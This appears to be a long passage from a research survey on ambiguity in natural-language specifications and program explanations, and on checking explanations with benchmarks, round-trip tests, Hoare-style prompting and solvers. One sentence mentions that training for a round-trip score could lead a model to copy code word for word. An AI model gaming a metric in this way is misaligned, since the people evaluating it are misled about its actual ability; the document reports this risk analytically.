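Ambiguity seldom made a program crash. On the ambiguous HumanEval tasks, 99% of GPT-4's programs ran, but only 35% were correct. A user would therefore get no warning that the model had chosen the wrong reading.

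Ambiguity probably accounts for only part of these losses. One HumanEval task is to write a function called `strlen` that returns the length of a string, and it comes with two examples. The ambiguous version calls for a way to determine "how much content" a text has. This could mean characters or words, but the rewrite also dropped the function's name, its input and output types and both examples. In another rewrite, letters that "stand tall" must "crouch" and vice versa, which is more a riddle about capital and small letters than an ambiguous request. The contradictory tasks measure something other than ambiguity. For example, no program can return the elements that two lists share while including only elements that are not in both.

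Yang and colleagues kept their rewrites closer to the originals, changing the length by less than 3% on average. They rewrote each of 1,304 tasks once for each of their four kinds of ambiguity, and people checked 1,312 of the 5,216 versions. Six models each wrote five programs for each version. The average share of correct programs fell by 7.2 percentage points.

Much of that average loss comes from GPT-4. It lost between 27 and 32 points on the tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark built around software libraries, regardless of the kind of ambiguity, but only 4 to 13 on the HumanEval tasks. The BigCodeBench losses are so large and uniform that they look more like a technical problem with the test than an effect of wording. Without GPT-4, the average loss is about 4 points.

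Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, tested what happens when a model can ask about unclear text. They deleted one to three facts from each of 419 contest-style tasks. If the model asked about a deleted fact, it got the true answer. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete tasks but only 41.1% of the incomplete ones, even though it could ask questions. It asked 0.7 questions per task on average, about one fewer than it needed. Models running without extended reasoning did especially badly on missing comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. The best of them asked about only one in eight of these rules.

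The paper's opening example is truly ambiguous. "Output the square of A + B" could mean (A + B)² or A² + B, which give 9 and 3 when A is 1 and B is 2. However, two of the three failures that Fang and colleagues analyse in detail don't come from ambiguity:

- In one problem, a stack starts with 100 cards, each with a 0 on it, and at most 100 operations follow, each adding or removing a card. The researchers deleted a sentence which guaranteed that there is always a card to remove. The model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. But the deleted sentence followed from the two numbers, and the paper marks no other deletion, so the program contradicted the 100 cards that the problem still mentioned.
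- Another problem asks for a shortest palindrome that starts with a given string. The researchers deleted an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model's program printed the string followed by its reverse, ABCCBA. The problem still asked for a "shortest" palindrome.

In both cases the model failed to use a condition it had been given. GPT-5's loss of 11 points may therefore be due to both ambiguity and ignored conditions.

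Wording seems to matter much less for repairs to large software projects. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 tasks in which an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B had to fix a reported issue. They predicted which tasks the agent would solve at least once, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on features of the wording, such as pronouns with several possible referents, scored 0.599. Predictions based on features of the correct fix and the project's files scored 0.861, and adding the wording features raised this only to 0.863. Wording influenced the predictions more for tasks of medium difficulty.

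This is good evidence against blaming most of an agent's failures on grammar, but weaker evidence about the effects of ambiguity. A sentence with three pronouns can be clear, and a phrase with none, such as "original array", can be ambiguous. An agent can also inspect and run the code to find out what an unclear report means, whereas a solver that has only a problem and an explanation cannot.

### When every program shares a misreading

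When a text has two meanings, a model can choose differently on different attempts. Yang and colleagues compared pairs of programs that the same model had written for the same HumanEval task. For GPT-4, 14% of pairs differed on at least one test with the original wording, and 28% did with ambiguous wording.

A model's programs can all agree even when the text they are based on is ambiguous. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) includes a task to remove "repeating" connections from a network. This could mean removing every copy of a connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and removing the rest. An example in the task shows that the first meaning is correct, but DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy in all 20 programs it wrote.

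Jia and colleagues built a system called SpecFix to repair such texts without asking the user:

1. A model writes 20 programs from the text, and the system groups those that behave alike.
2. If any group passes all the examples in the task, the system selects the largest such group. If none does, the model repairs a program from the largest group until it passes.
3. The model compares the selected program with the rejected ones and makes the smallest change to the text that allows only the selected behaviour.
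4. The model writes new programs from the changed text. The system keeps the change if they agree better with one another and with the examples.

For the network task, SpecFix added "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input", and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote the correct program consistently.

Across three models and extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, SpecFix changed 24% of the tasks. The share of correct programs for those tasks rose by about 15 percentage points on average, or 34% in relative terms. Over all tasks the gain was about 3.6 points. (Jia and colleagues describe it as an absolute gain of 4.3%, but their own table gives that figure only as a relative gain.)

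Simply asking a model to find and resolve ambiguities made the results slightly worse in all six combinations of model and benchmark. One reason may be that models are poor at recognising ambiguity. When Yang and colleagues asked models whether tasks were ambiguous, only about half of the tasks the models flagged were actually ambiguous. Half the tasks in each comparison were clear, so a model that flagged every task would have been right about as often.

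SpecFix's gains came mainly from the examples. In a test with GPT-4o on HumanEval, results improved by 0.9% when the programs were made to agree with one another, by 4.2% when they were made to agree with the examples, and by 6.8% with both. This fits the network task, where the 20 programs already agreed and only the example revealed the mistake.

### From problem statements to explanations

An ambiguous explanation should usually do less harm than an ambiguous problem statement, because the solver can often settle the meaning by going back to the problem, as with the rule for a move in Sign Swap. If the problem statement is unclear, the solver may have no way to find out what its author meant. The exception is a solver instructed to follow the explanation exactly, like the one in Hadhoud and colleagues' study of editorials. None of these experiments measured the difference between the two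 kinds of ambiguity. Measuring it would require an intact problem and two explanations that differ in a single phrase, one clear and one ambiguous.

SpecFix's method should work better for explanations than for problem statements, because an explanation comes with an accepted program. A system could compare each new program with the accepted one instead of inferring the intended behaviour from a few examples. For the Sign Swap sentence, the comparison would show that some programs give the wrong answer for 1, −2, 3, and the system could then prompt the explainer for a wording that rules them out.

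### Translating code into words and back

A round-trip test makes this comparison directly. One model describes a piece of code, the same model or another writes new code from the description, and tests check whether the new code behaves like the original. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used the method to evaluate models without having people write or grade descriptions. The score is the share of rewritten programs that pass, averaged over several descriptions of each piece of code.

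A model may be able to guess the code from its surroundings, even if the description is useless. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the description replaced by "TODO: Implement." and subtracted that score from the original. They called the difference the lift. On HumanEval, Google's Gemini Pro scored 34.8% with its own descriptions and had a lift of 19.6 points, so it scored about 15% with the placeholder. A small version of PaLM 2, an older Google model, had a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help. The solver test in the 2023 study was a similar round trip, and its control was the set of attempts without a hint.

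Round trips are good at detecting lost information. In one example, Gemini Pro wrote three descriptions of a few lines of code that update a record of recently seen items once that record is full. One description left out the condition that the record must be full, and the program written from it failed.

*Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (Hamidi, Richter and colleagues, 2026) includes a function that turns text into a comment and adds a space unless the text starts with one of six characters. GPT-4o-mini's description did not specify the punctuation marks, and the new program checked for different ones. Hamidi and colleagues wanted such faulty programs to measure how well a set of tests catches mistakes. They had GPT-4o-mini describe 40 functions from real projects and write ten new versions of each. Even when the prompt asked for precise descriptions, only 2% of the new versions behaved like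 the original under the tests. About 66% ran but behaved differently, and 33% crashed.

Lost information does not explain all of these failures. Hamidi and colleagues suspect that many functions depended on other parts of the project, which the model was not given. A failed round trip may therefore result from a fault in the description, a fault in the new code or missing context.

Passing also doesn't prove that a description is clear. Another of Gemini Pro's descriptions included the instruction to "discard the oldest element", which could mean removing it from the record or only ceasing to count it. The original code read the element without removing it, while the new code removed it. The new code still passed because this kind of record automatically drops its oldest element when a new one arrives. The ambiguity was harmless there, but it could matter to someone who used the description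 with an ordinary list.

Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could also get a perfect score by repeating the code word for word, and that training a model to maximise the score could encourage this. They limited descriptions to 128 characters, which makes copying harder. The step-by-step descriptions in the 2023 study, which were nearly programs in English, had no such limit.

The two models may also share a misreading. Suppose a program keeps the first copy of each connection in a network, and DeepSeek-V3 describes it as removing "repeating" connections. DeepSeek-V3 would probably interpret its own description as intended and pass, although a person could reasonably remove every copy of a connection that appears twice. Using a different model as the solver might help, but not if it interprets ambiguous wording the same way. Jia and colleagues found that texts repaired for one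 model also improved other models' results, by 9.6% on average. This suggests that different models share some misreadings, though clearer text could also help for other reasons.

Allamanis and colleagues had the same model write and read each description because they wanted to score models, and one model's poor description would unfairly lower another's score. To test an explanation, it makes more sense to use several solvers and withhold the problem statement, so that they can't use it to correct the wording. The tests must also include inputs on which the possible readings give different answers. Neither misreading of the Sign Swap sentence would show up on a list that is already in order, since all the programs answer "yes".

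Even a well-designed round trip tests only the description, as the solver test in the 2023 study did. An accurate description of the reordering program's steps would pass even if it came with GPT-4's false claim that the first number equals zero.

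## Why natural language is harder to make precise than a programming language

Li and colleagues attributed the ambiguity in GPT-3.5's explanation of Sign Swap to natural language itself. The program compares `b` with `sorted(b)` rather than using a phrase like "the original array", so anyone who knows Python can work out what the comparison means without guessing what the programmer had in mind.

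### How rules fix the meaning of code

The grammar of a programming language gives every legal program exactly one structure. In Python, `2 + 3 * 4` is 14 because the multiplication comes first, and `-2 ** 2` is −4 because the power comes before the minus sign. Many people expect 4, but they can run the code and see that they misread it. English has no rule that decides whether "Output the square of A + B", the example from *ClarifyCodeBench*, means (A + B)² or A² + B.

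A programming language's scoping rules determine what each name refers to. If two Python functions each assign a value to `total`, each has its own `total`, and changing one doesn't affect the other. English has no comparable rule for "it" or "the array" in a paragraph that has mentioned two arrays.

Finally, a semantics builds the meaning of a whole program from the meanings of its parts. Bouras and colleagues set out such rules for While, a very small language with only assignments, sequences, `if` statements, one kind of loop and whole numbers. The rules work out what is true after a piece of code from what was true before it:

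- For two commands in a row, work out what is true after the first, and use that as the precondition of the second.
- For an `if`, work out each branch separately. One branch starts with the test being true and the other with it being false. Afterwards, the result of one branch or the other holds.

Suppose x is a positive whole number. A program subtracts 1 from x, then sets y to 1 if x is 0 and to 2 otherwise. After the subtraction, x ≥ 0, so the program ends with either x = 0 and y = 1, or x > 0 and y = 2. No step of this calculation depends on what the program is for. The rule for loops refers to itself, which makes the answer hard to compute, but there is still only one answer.

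### How listeners settle a sentence

People rarely notice that a sentence has several meanings, because they immediately discard most of them. *Remarks on Abstracto* (Geurts and Meertens, 1978), an article about notations for algorithms, gives the example of little Johnny, who "has grown another foot". Grammatically, this could mean that he now has an extra foot, but listeners reject that meaning because they know how children grow.

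Ambiguity of this kind is normal. Wasow's *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated* points out that most words have several dictionary definitions and that more frequent words tend to be more ambiguous. The philosopher Paul Grice listed "Avoid ambiguity" among the maxims of conversation, but speakers routinely break it for no apparent purpose.

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, argue that ambiguity does have a purpose, which is to save effort. They measure a listener's uncertainty with entropy, the average number of bits of information needed to identify the intended meaning. For a set M of possible meanings, where P(m) is the probability of meaning m, the entropy is

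H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

If "run" is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, the entropy is 1 bit. If the context makes the noun 90% likely, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. Whenever the context C is informative about the meaning M, the average entropy for a listener who knows C, H[M | C], is smaller than H[M]. An efficient speaker supplies only H[M | C] bits, which is too little for a listener who doesn't know the context, so an efficient language will look ambiguous out of context.

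Reusing easy words for several meanings also saves effort. "Run" is short, and it can mean both a run in baseball and a run in a stocking because the two seldom come up in the same conversation. If this is right, easy words should have more meanings than difficult ones. Piantadosi and colleagues found that shorter and more frequent words did have more meanings in English, German and Dutch. Words with more typical sound sequences mostly did too, although English homophones showed a slight trend the other way.

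The linguist Noam Chomsky cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. In *Language is only used for communication*, Svenonius defends him and calls the efficiency argument against him seriously flawed, because Chomsky was concerned with a human capacity for structured symbolic computation. Whoever is right, explanations of programs depend on listeners using context to choose a meaning.

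The efficiency argument assumes that speaker and listener share nearly the same knowledge of the language and the world, and can use the context equally well. Explanations of programs often violate this assumption. GPT-3.5 had the code when it wrote "the original array", but a programmer who has only the sentence can't tell which array it meant. Piantadosi and colleagues also say that not every ambiguity is efficient, and a phrase is inefficient if it leaves out something the context doesn't supply. Pilots on a noisy radio channel say "Bravo" for B because the longer word is less likely to be misheard. Writing `b` instead of "the original array" also reduces the risk of misunderstanding, and it is shorter.

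### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

A text can leave its reader guessing in several ways. Its wording can be ambiguous, with two or more distinct meanings, or vague, with one meaning whose boundaries are unclear. The text can also be silent about a feature of the problem, which means that nothing in it covers that feature.

| Fault | Instruction | What the programmer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
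| Ambiguity | Put as many words as possible on each line | Whether to fill the lines in order, or only to use as few as possible |
| Vagueness | Warn the user if the file is large | Where "large" begins |
| Silence | Set `Alarm` to true if a word is too long | What value `Alarm` has otherwise |

The instructions about lines and `Alarm` come from a text-formatting problem in which a program receives a text and must print the same words on lines of limited length. Meyer (1985) examined this problem in detail in *Etapes sur le chemin du genie logiciel*, a thesis that includes his article "On Formalism in Specifications".

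Suppose each line can hold at most 10 characters and the text is WHO WHAT WHEN. The program could print WHO WHAT on one line and WHEN on the next, or WHO on one line and WHAT WHEN on the next. If it has to fit as many words as possible on each line before starting the next, only the first layout is right. If it only has to use as few lines as possible, both are right. Whoever wrote the instruction can remove the ambiguity by choosing one meaning.

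A programmer can't write a check for "large" without choosing a boundary, so the code will contain something like `size > 5000000`. The number may be a poor choice, but every computer that runs the program will apply the same one.

Adding the missing statement fixes a silence. Meyer concedes that the right value for `Alarm` is obvious when there is no error, but adds that only programmers who have never had a bug from an unset variable can dismiss the omission. An omitted condition in an explanation is also a silence, as are most of the cases that Yang and colleagues call vagueness.

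### A specification that careful authors kept getting wrong

*On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog post about Meyer's article, tells the history of the text-formatting problem. The computer scientist Peter Naur published it in 1969 with a program and a proof that the program was correct. Goodenough and Gerhart later found seven errors in the program. They blamed the errors partly on Naur's specification, so they carefully wrote a longer one. Meyer found six of his seven kinds of fault in their text, even though he thought that if anyone had ever specified a programming problem carefully in natural language, they had.

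| Fault | What it is | Example from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Words that add no information about the problem | "Non-empty sequence" and then "one or more characters" for the same idea |
| Silence | A feature that the text does not cover | The value of `Alarm` when there is no error |
| Overspecification | Features of a solution instead of the problem | A special end-of-text character, needed only because of the programming language |
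| Contradiction | Statements that cannot both be true | The input ends with the end-of-text character but may also have a "trailing break" |
| Ambiguity | A wording with at least two interpretations | "The point of an error" could be the last acceptable letter or the end of the last acceptable word |
| Forward reference | A term used before its definition | The end-of-text character appears three times before the text defines it |
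| Wishful thinking | A requirement that nobody could realistically check | None |

Meyer (2018), in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*, says the list is one of the reasons the article attracted attention. One flaw in the list is that Meyer treats "remorse", a restriction that the author adds long after the definition it belongs to, as a kind of noise. The blog post points out that a late restriction adds information, so by Meyer's own definition it can't be noise.

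Goodenough and Gerhart define a line as the characters between successive newlines. By this definition, the first and last lines of a text don't count as lines, because they have a newline on one side only. If a program prints WHO WHAT WHEN as a single row of 13 characters, the output contains no newline and therefore no lines, so it satisfies the limit of 10 characters per line. Goodenough and Gerhart obviously didn't intend this. The mistake probably survived because readers already know what a line is and hardly look at the definition.

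Translating the definition into mathematics exposes the problem. The length of the longest line becomes the largest number in a set of line lengths. An empty set has no largest number, so anyone who writes the formula has to ask what happens when the text has no newlines. Meyer therefore defined the maximum line length as the length of the longest run of characters without a newline. His first formula for this fails on an empty text, which the same check catches. He then translated the corrected formula back into English: "Any consecutive MAXPOS + 1 characters should include a new_line", where MAXPOS is the limit on line length. This rule correctly excludes the row of 13 characters.

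Meyer's formal specification is also incomplete, because it doesn't define what to do with a word that is too long. But he could derive from it exactly which inputs have an acceptable output, and so which ones still need a rule. Nothing in the English text similarly shows that the value of `Alarm` is missing.

Meyer chose this problem to show what a formal specification adds even to a very careful English one, but we can't infer from a single example how often careful English fails. Some of his complaints are also debatable. He saw a contradiction in calling the input both a stream of characters and a sequence of words, but one reader of the blog post replied that the text says only that the input "can be viewed" as words. The example is still good evidence that care alone is not enough, since experts wrote the second version to correct the first.

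### Dijkstra's case against programming in English

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra doubted that programming would become easier if machines understood English, as some people in the 1970s hoped. He argued that communicating across the interface between a person and a machine takes work, so the choice of interface affects the total amount of work as well as how it is divided. Switching to English could therefore mean more work for both.

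He also thought that people underrate formal notation. Manipulating a formal text means following only a few simple rules, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that English feels natural because we can easily use it to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

GPT-4 claimed that the first number in the reordering problem always equals zero. The claim is just as false when written as the Python line `assert a[0] == 0`, but it is much easier to refute, because the line would stop the program on the first valid input.

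Dijkstra's historical argument is weaker. He wrote that Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and that progress had to wait for the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. He supported this with a few sentences of history. Euclid justified his algorithm for the greatest common divisor in words and diagrams about 1,900 years before Vieta, so a sound argument doesn't require symbols, though they help.

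In an earlier piece about programming languages that imitate English, Dijkstra warned that the familiar words would mislead someone who has to check a program and understands the problem but not programming. That person would probably be satisfied once they recognised the problem. Explanations in English carry a similar risk even for experts who, like the raters in the 2023 study, already know why the program works.

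### Where the contrast breaks down

Programming languages have gaps in their definitions too. Meyer recounts that the original Algol 60 report allowed arrays that kept their contents from one use to the next, and arrays whose size could change with each use. An array with both properties would have to keep its contents and also be rebuilt at a new size, and later versions of the language banned the combination. The C standard places no requirement on what a program does when the sum of two signed integers is too large for its type. *Programming Languages What To Demand And How To Assess Them* (1976) criticizes programs that depend so heavily on details of the hardware that nobody can understand them without knowing those details. These gaps matter, but language designers can list them and sometimes close them, which nobody could do for English.

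A formal text can also leave a choice open on purpose while still defining exactly which results are right. Meyer's thesis uses a form of `if` borrowed from Dijkstra, in which every branch has its own test and the machine may take any branch whose test is true. One example finds the absolute value of x with a branch for x ≥ 0 and another for x ≤ 0. When x is 0, the machine may take either branch, and both give 0. Meyer's formal specification of the text-formatting problem also allows both layouts of WHO WHAT WHEN.

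People use mathematical notation less strictly when they write for other people. Bouras and colleagues write the result of the assignment x := e as Pre[x ↦ e], where Pre is the precondition. This notation can mean "give x the new value e in every state that Pre describes" or "replace x with e in the formula Pre". Suppose the precondition is x > 0, for whole numbers, and the command is x := x − 1. The first reading gives x ≥ 0, which is correct. The second gives x − 1 > 0, which is false afterwards if x started at 1. A reader has to know which convention applies, just as with an English phrase.

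Mathematicians write most of their proofs in prose, and other mathematicians usually understand them, so English can be precise enough for a correctness argument. They define a term before they use it and refer to an object by the same letter throughout, as the proof for the reordering program does when it calls the last number M. But prose has no equivalent of a compiler, which rejects many careless programs.

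English can also express things that code doesn't show. Bouras and colleagues give this example of a Hoare triple with English conditions:

```
{ x is a full name }
x = x.split()[0]
{ x is a first name }
```

One program is described in English as returning a person's first name, and its code keeps whatever comes before the first space. Without the description, a reader couldn't tell whether the code was meant for names, dates or addresses. But the description is true only under conditions that it leaves out. "Mary Ann Smith" becomes "Mary", and if the family name comes first, the program returns the family name. Replacing the description with a formal condition such as "x contains no spaces" would remove the doubt, but readers would no longer know what the code is for. A formal condition can also be wrong, or correct but too weak to be useful.

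### Controlled languages and restricted notations

One compromise is to use a restricted form of English. Kuhn (2014), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, describes 100 such languages, the oldest from 1930, and finds that they span the range between ordinary English and formal languages such as propositional logic. Attempto Controlled English, near the formal end, is a fragment of English that software can translate unambiguously into first-order logic.

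Other controlled languages are for people. The web page *Controlled Natural Language* gives the standard wording for a ship that has hit an iceberg: "I am fast in ice. I require assistance". A trained sailor knows that "fast" means stuck here, but anyone else could think it refers to speed. A controlled language removes ambiguity only for people who have learned its rules, and because it looks like English, others may not realise that there are rules to learn.

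NILE is a formal notation whose expressions can follow the structure of an English sentence. Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues (2026) designed it for computer science students who have to describe sets of strings in words. A language model translates the student's description into NILE, and an algorithm compares the result with the correct expression.

In one example, the correct answer is "strings with three consecutive a's", which becomes `HAS(REP(=3,a))`. A student who writes only "strings with three a's" gets `HAS(=3,a)`. The second expression accepts abaa, which it shouldn't, and rejects aaaa, which it should accept. By comparing the two expressions, the algorithm can detect that the student forgot to require consecutive letters.

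Each NILE expression has one meaning, built up from its parts, but translating English into NILE still involves a guess. "Three a's" could mean exactly three or at least three, but `HAS(=3,a)` means exactly three. When Kneisel and colleagues assessed the students' descriptions by hand, they counted a description as correct if any plausible reading matched the exercise.

GPT-OSS-120B translated 92% of 2,040 student descriptions into NILE expressions with the right meaning, compared with 80% for the standard notations. On the harder type of exercise, with data the researchers had not looked at while designing the system, the figures were 71% and 54%. NILE is therefore a useful intermediate language for a narrow subject. It can describe only sets of strings, so it couldn't express the argument for Sign Swap.

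### English as a programming medium today

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in English would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". Such machines now exist, and many people find them easy to use. Haldar argues in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* that Dijkstra would have been wrong to reject vibe-coding, in which people describe the software they want and a model writes the code.

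English works well for instructing a model when the user can see the result and ask for changes. Someone who wants a bigger heading on a web page doesn't have to give a size in pixels, because they can ask for a smaller one if it comes out too large. The model also has much of the background knowledge that listeners use to work out what a sentence means, which the machines of the 1970s did not.

But the computer still runs code. The model now writes this formal text, and the user may never read it. Asking for changes corrects only the faults the user notices. A heading of the wrong size is easy to see, but a Sign Swap program that compares the wrong arrays still prints a plausible "yes" or "no" for every list.

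### Undefined names and unclear referents

Unlike a program, an explanation can't be run to check for errors. If the last line of the Sign Swap program compared `c` with `sorted(b)`, and nothing had defined `c`, Python would stop there with an error. GPT-3.5's sentence about "the original array" has a similar defect, but it reads smoothly, and a reader may assume it means one array without noticing that it could mean another.

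Python's check catches only undefined names, so it misses the mistake in `numbers == sorted(b)`, which uses the input list where the program should use the new one. Both names exist, so the program runs and gives wrong answers. But it gives the same wrong answers to everyone, and a single test with 1, −2, 3 exposes the mistake. By contrast, two people who read the ambiguous sentence may write different programs, and the one who gets it right has no reason to report a problem.

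Meyer advised keeping English descriptions short and leaving the fine points to a formal specification. One reader of the blog post about his article objected that many people will ignore the mathematics and work from the ambiguous English. Meyer's advice is still easy to follow when describing an accepted program, because the code is already a formal text. An explainer can use the program's own names, and a reader who is unsure what "the original array" means can look at the last line of the code.

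The reason a program is correct usually isn't written in its code. For example, the Sign Swap code doesn't state that repeated swaps can put the minus signs anywhere. If the writer of an explanation words that claim badly or leaves it out, the reader can't find out what the writer meant by rereading the program, and has to reconstruct the argument from the rules of the problem.

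## Checking an explanation step by step

Software can do part of that reconstruction by splitting the argument into small steps and checking whether each one follows from the earlier ones. Some methods keep the steps in English and have a model judge them. Others translate the steps into logic and check them with a solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be false.

### Describing the program's state in English

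HoarePrompt, the method that Bouras and colleagues built on Hoare triples with English conditions, writes its own explanation of a program before judging it:

1. A model extracts the precondition from the problem, which is a description of the valid inputs.
2. The model goes through the program block by block. It reads the description of the state before a block and writes one for the state after it. For an `if`, it describes each branch separately and then merges the results.
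3. For a loop, it describes the state after each of the first three passes, then uses these descriptions as examples for describing the whole loop.
4. HoarePrompt inserts the most important descriptions into the code as comments, and the model judges whether the program meets the requirements.

One of the paper's examples is a loop that finds the smallest difference between the first number in a list and any other. When Qwen2.5-72B had to describe the whole loop at once, it wrote that the loop finds the smallest difference between neighbouring numbers. It made the same mistake after first describing one pass, but not after describing three. The model is still guessing from three examples, though, and nothing checks that a fourth pass behaves the same way, whereas a proof with a loop invariant would cover every pass.

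The comments can make a bug easier to see. In another example, a program should find the largest product of any run of neighbouring numbers, but a wrongly indented line updates the best result only once, after the loop. HoarePrompt's comment shows that the result covers only runs that end at the last number. Llama 3.1 70B found the bug in all 60 attempts with the comments, and in 30 of 60 without them.

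For the main test, Bouras and colleagues collected 645 programs that people had submitted to Codeforces in the first half of 2024. Half of them were incorrect, and many of these were the last failed attempt before a correct one. The researchers scored the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct programs the model accepted and rejected, and FP and TN are the corresponding counts for incorrect programs. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.

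| Model | MCC, asked to think step by step | MCC, HoarePrompt | Correct programs HoarePrompt accepted | Incorrect programs HoarePrompt accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.085 | 0.159 | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.123 | 0.231 | 59% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.193 | 0.259 | 67% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.157 | 0.250 | 90% | 69% |

The average MCC rose by 61%, from 0.140 to 0.225, which is still low. The gain came from accepting more correct programs. On average, HoarePrompt accepted 71% of them, up from about 60% with the step-by-step prompt, but it also accepted 50% of the incorrect programs, up from 46%, so it caught fewer bugs. Only Qwen2.5-72B caught more bugs with HoarePrompt than without it.

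HoarePrompt used about 64 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as the step-by-step prompt. A version that described each loop in one go used about six times as many and kept a little under half the gain.

All four models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The newest model in the paper, GPT-4.1, appears only in a smaller experiment on writing programs. It solved 47 of 100 problems with feedback from HoarePrompt, 42 with feedback from tests it had written, and 37 with no feedback.

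Bouras and colleagues also read HoarePrompt's wrong verdicts, but they don't report how common each fault was. Some descriptions left out an edge case, which was then missing from the rest of the explanation because each description builds on the one before. Others generalised a loop wrongly. Sometimes the model accepted a program because its structure resembled the problem statement, even though the comments contradicted that verdict. This partly supports the suspicion that models approve code because it looks right.

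### Finding the step that does not follow

Li and colleagues, in their 2026 work on loop invariants, used a solver to do the checking. Their tool, LORIS, handles C programs with a single loop. Their main example is the loop for which GPT-4o left out the upper bound on j. A second variable, a, starts at 0, and each pass through the loop raises or lowers it by one. The program must end with a between −m and m. GPT-4o proposed the invariants −(j − 1) ≤ a ≤ j − 1, j ≥ 1 and m > 0, but a verification tool could not prove from them that a ends in that range.

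Telling the model only that its invariants were insufficient didn't help. It replaced the first invariant with −m ≤ a ≤ m, the result it had to prove. This doesn't work as an invariant because a pass that starts with a = m could raise a to m + 1.

LORIS instead asks the model to prove the failed claim in numbered English steps. A separate session of the model translates each step into logical implications, and a solver checks them one at a time. GPT-4o's proof said that j > m when the loop ends and then substituted j = m + 1. The translated step was

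(j > m) ⟹ (j = m + 1)

The solver rejected it. If m is 3, for example, j could be 5, and the proposed invariants would then allow a to be 4. LORIS gave the model the failed step and the reason it failed. The model added the missing bound, j ≤ m + 1, and the verification succeeded.

With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs (96.7%) in at least one of five runs. The paper reports a lower success rate, 93.1%, because it counts runs instead of programs. Of the 2,300 runs, 2,141 succeeded, 882 of them after a failed first attempt and feedback. Two earlier tools solved 414 and 409 of the programs with the same model and the same limits on time and tokens. The study doesn't test whether the model would do as well by retrying without being told which step failed, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from locating the error.

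Checking one step at a time also misses mistakes in the overall plan. One program that LORIS failed to solve has a branch that changes the sign of y but can never run. The model treated the branch as reachable, and after feedback it kept adjusting its invariants for negative values of y instead of checking whether the branch could run.

More recent models also leave gaps between steps. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had to explain in their own words why two versions of a graphics program are equivalent. Both versions process a row of pixels and must reset x and y to 0 for each pixel. The first version does this when it finishes a pixel, and the second does it when it starts the next one.

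Both models correctly called the programs equivalent. But Opus 5.5 claimed that x and y are the same in both versions at the start of every pass through the outer loop. In one run, x is 0 at that point in the first version but 5 in the second. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't make this claim, but it never said how the two versions are related between the resets, which its argument needed. The paper chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur, only that a 2026 model can still reach the right verdict with a gap in its argument.

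The study then asked five models to write proofs in a format that software can check. Each claim in a proof identifies a piece of each of the two programs and states what must hold before and after those pieces run. The checker tests the claims and whether each one establishes the conditions that the next one requires. In 161 of GPT-6 Luna's first proofs, every claim that the model left unproved was valid, but 23 of these proofs failed because a claim didn't establish the conditions required by the next. In a similar failure by Opus 5.5, the facts established so far allowed a variable to be 3 where the next step required it to be 2.

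GLM-5.3 more often made a false claim. In one proof, it had to compare two loops, one that sets `weight` to `counter` times `factor` and one that sets it to `counter` times 2. Its invariant included the condition that each variable has the same value in both programs, but omitted the condition that `factor` is 2. If `counter` is −3 and `factor` is −1, the first loop gives 3 and the second gives −6. This recent model made the same kind of omission as models did in 2023, but here a solver found it and supplied the counterexample.

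### Starting conditions and declared assumptions

A proof can start from wrong facts even if all its steps are valid. Li and colleagues tried their method with Gemini 3 Flash on an extended version of Euclid's algorithm that has one loop inside another. The model had to prove that a variable c is not negative when the inner loop starts. It relied on a line near the top of the program that sets c to 0. But the program sets c to a just before the inner loop, so the proof needs a ≥ 0. After feedback, the model added a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 to the outer loop's invariant.

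The printed program has a similar gap. It copies its first input into a without requiring that input to be non-negative, so a ≥ 0 can be false before the outer loop begins. The researchers presumably assumed the inputs are non-negative.

HoarePrompt can make the opposite mistake and add a condition that isn't in the problem. In one worked example in its prompt, a function should return True if a number is not prime. The problem mentions only integers, but the example gives the precondition "n is an integer greater than 1". The function returns False for 1, which is wrong because 1 is not prime. The added condition excludes that input, so a model that relies on the condition can miss the bug. Contest problems state their input ranges, which makes such additions less likely.

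In the equivalence study, models could leave a claim unproved if they declared it as an assumption. The solver then tried to validate the assumption, and if the solver succeeded, the checker could accept the whole proof. Declaring the gap is more honest than hiding it, but an accepted proof may therefore contain little reasoning by the model.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each ended up with accepted proofs on 146 of the 200 tasks. Assumptions covered 6.6% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.6% in Luna's. Ninety-three of Sol's proofs contained no assumptions, compared with two of Luna's. Before any feedback, 38 of Luna's 81 accepted proofs derived nothing about any statement and relied entirely on the solver.

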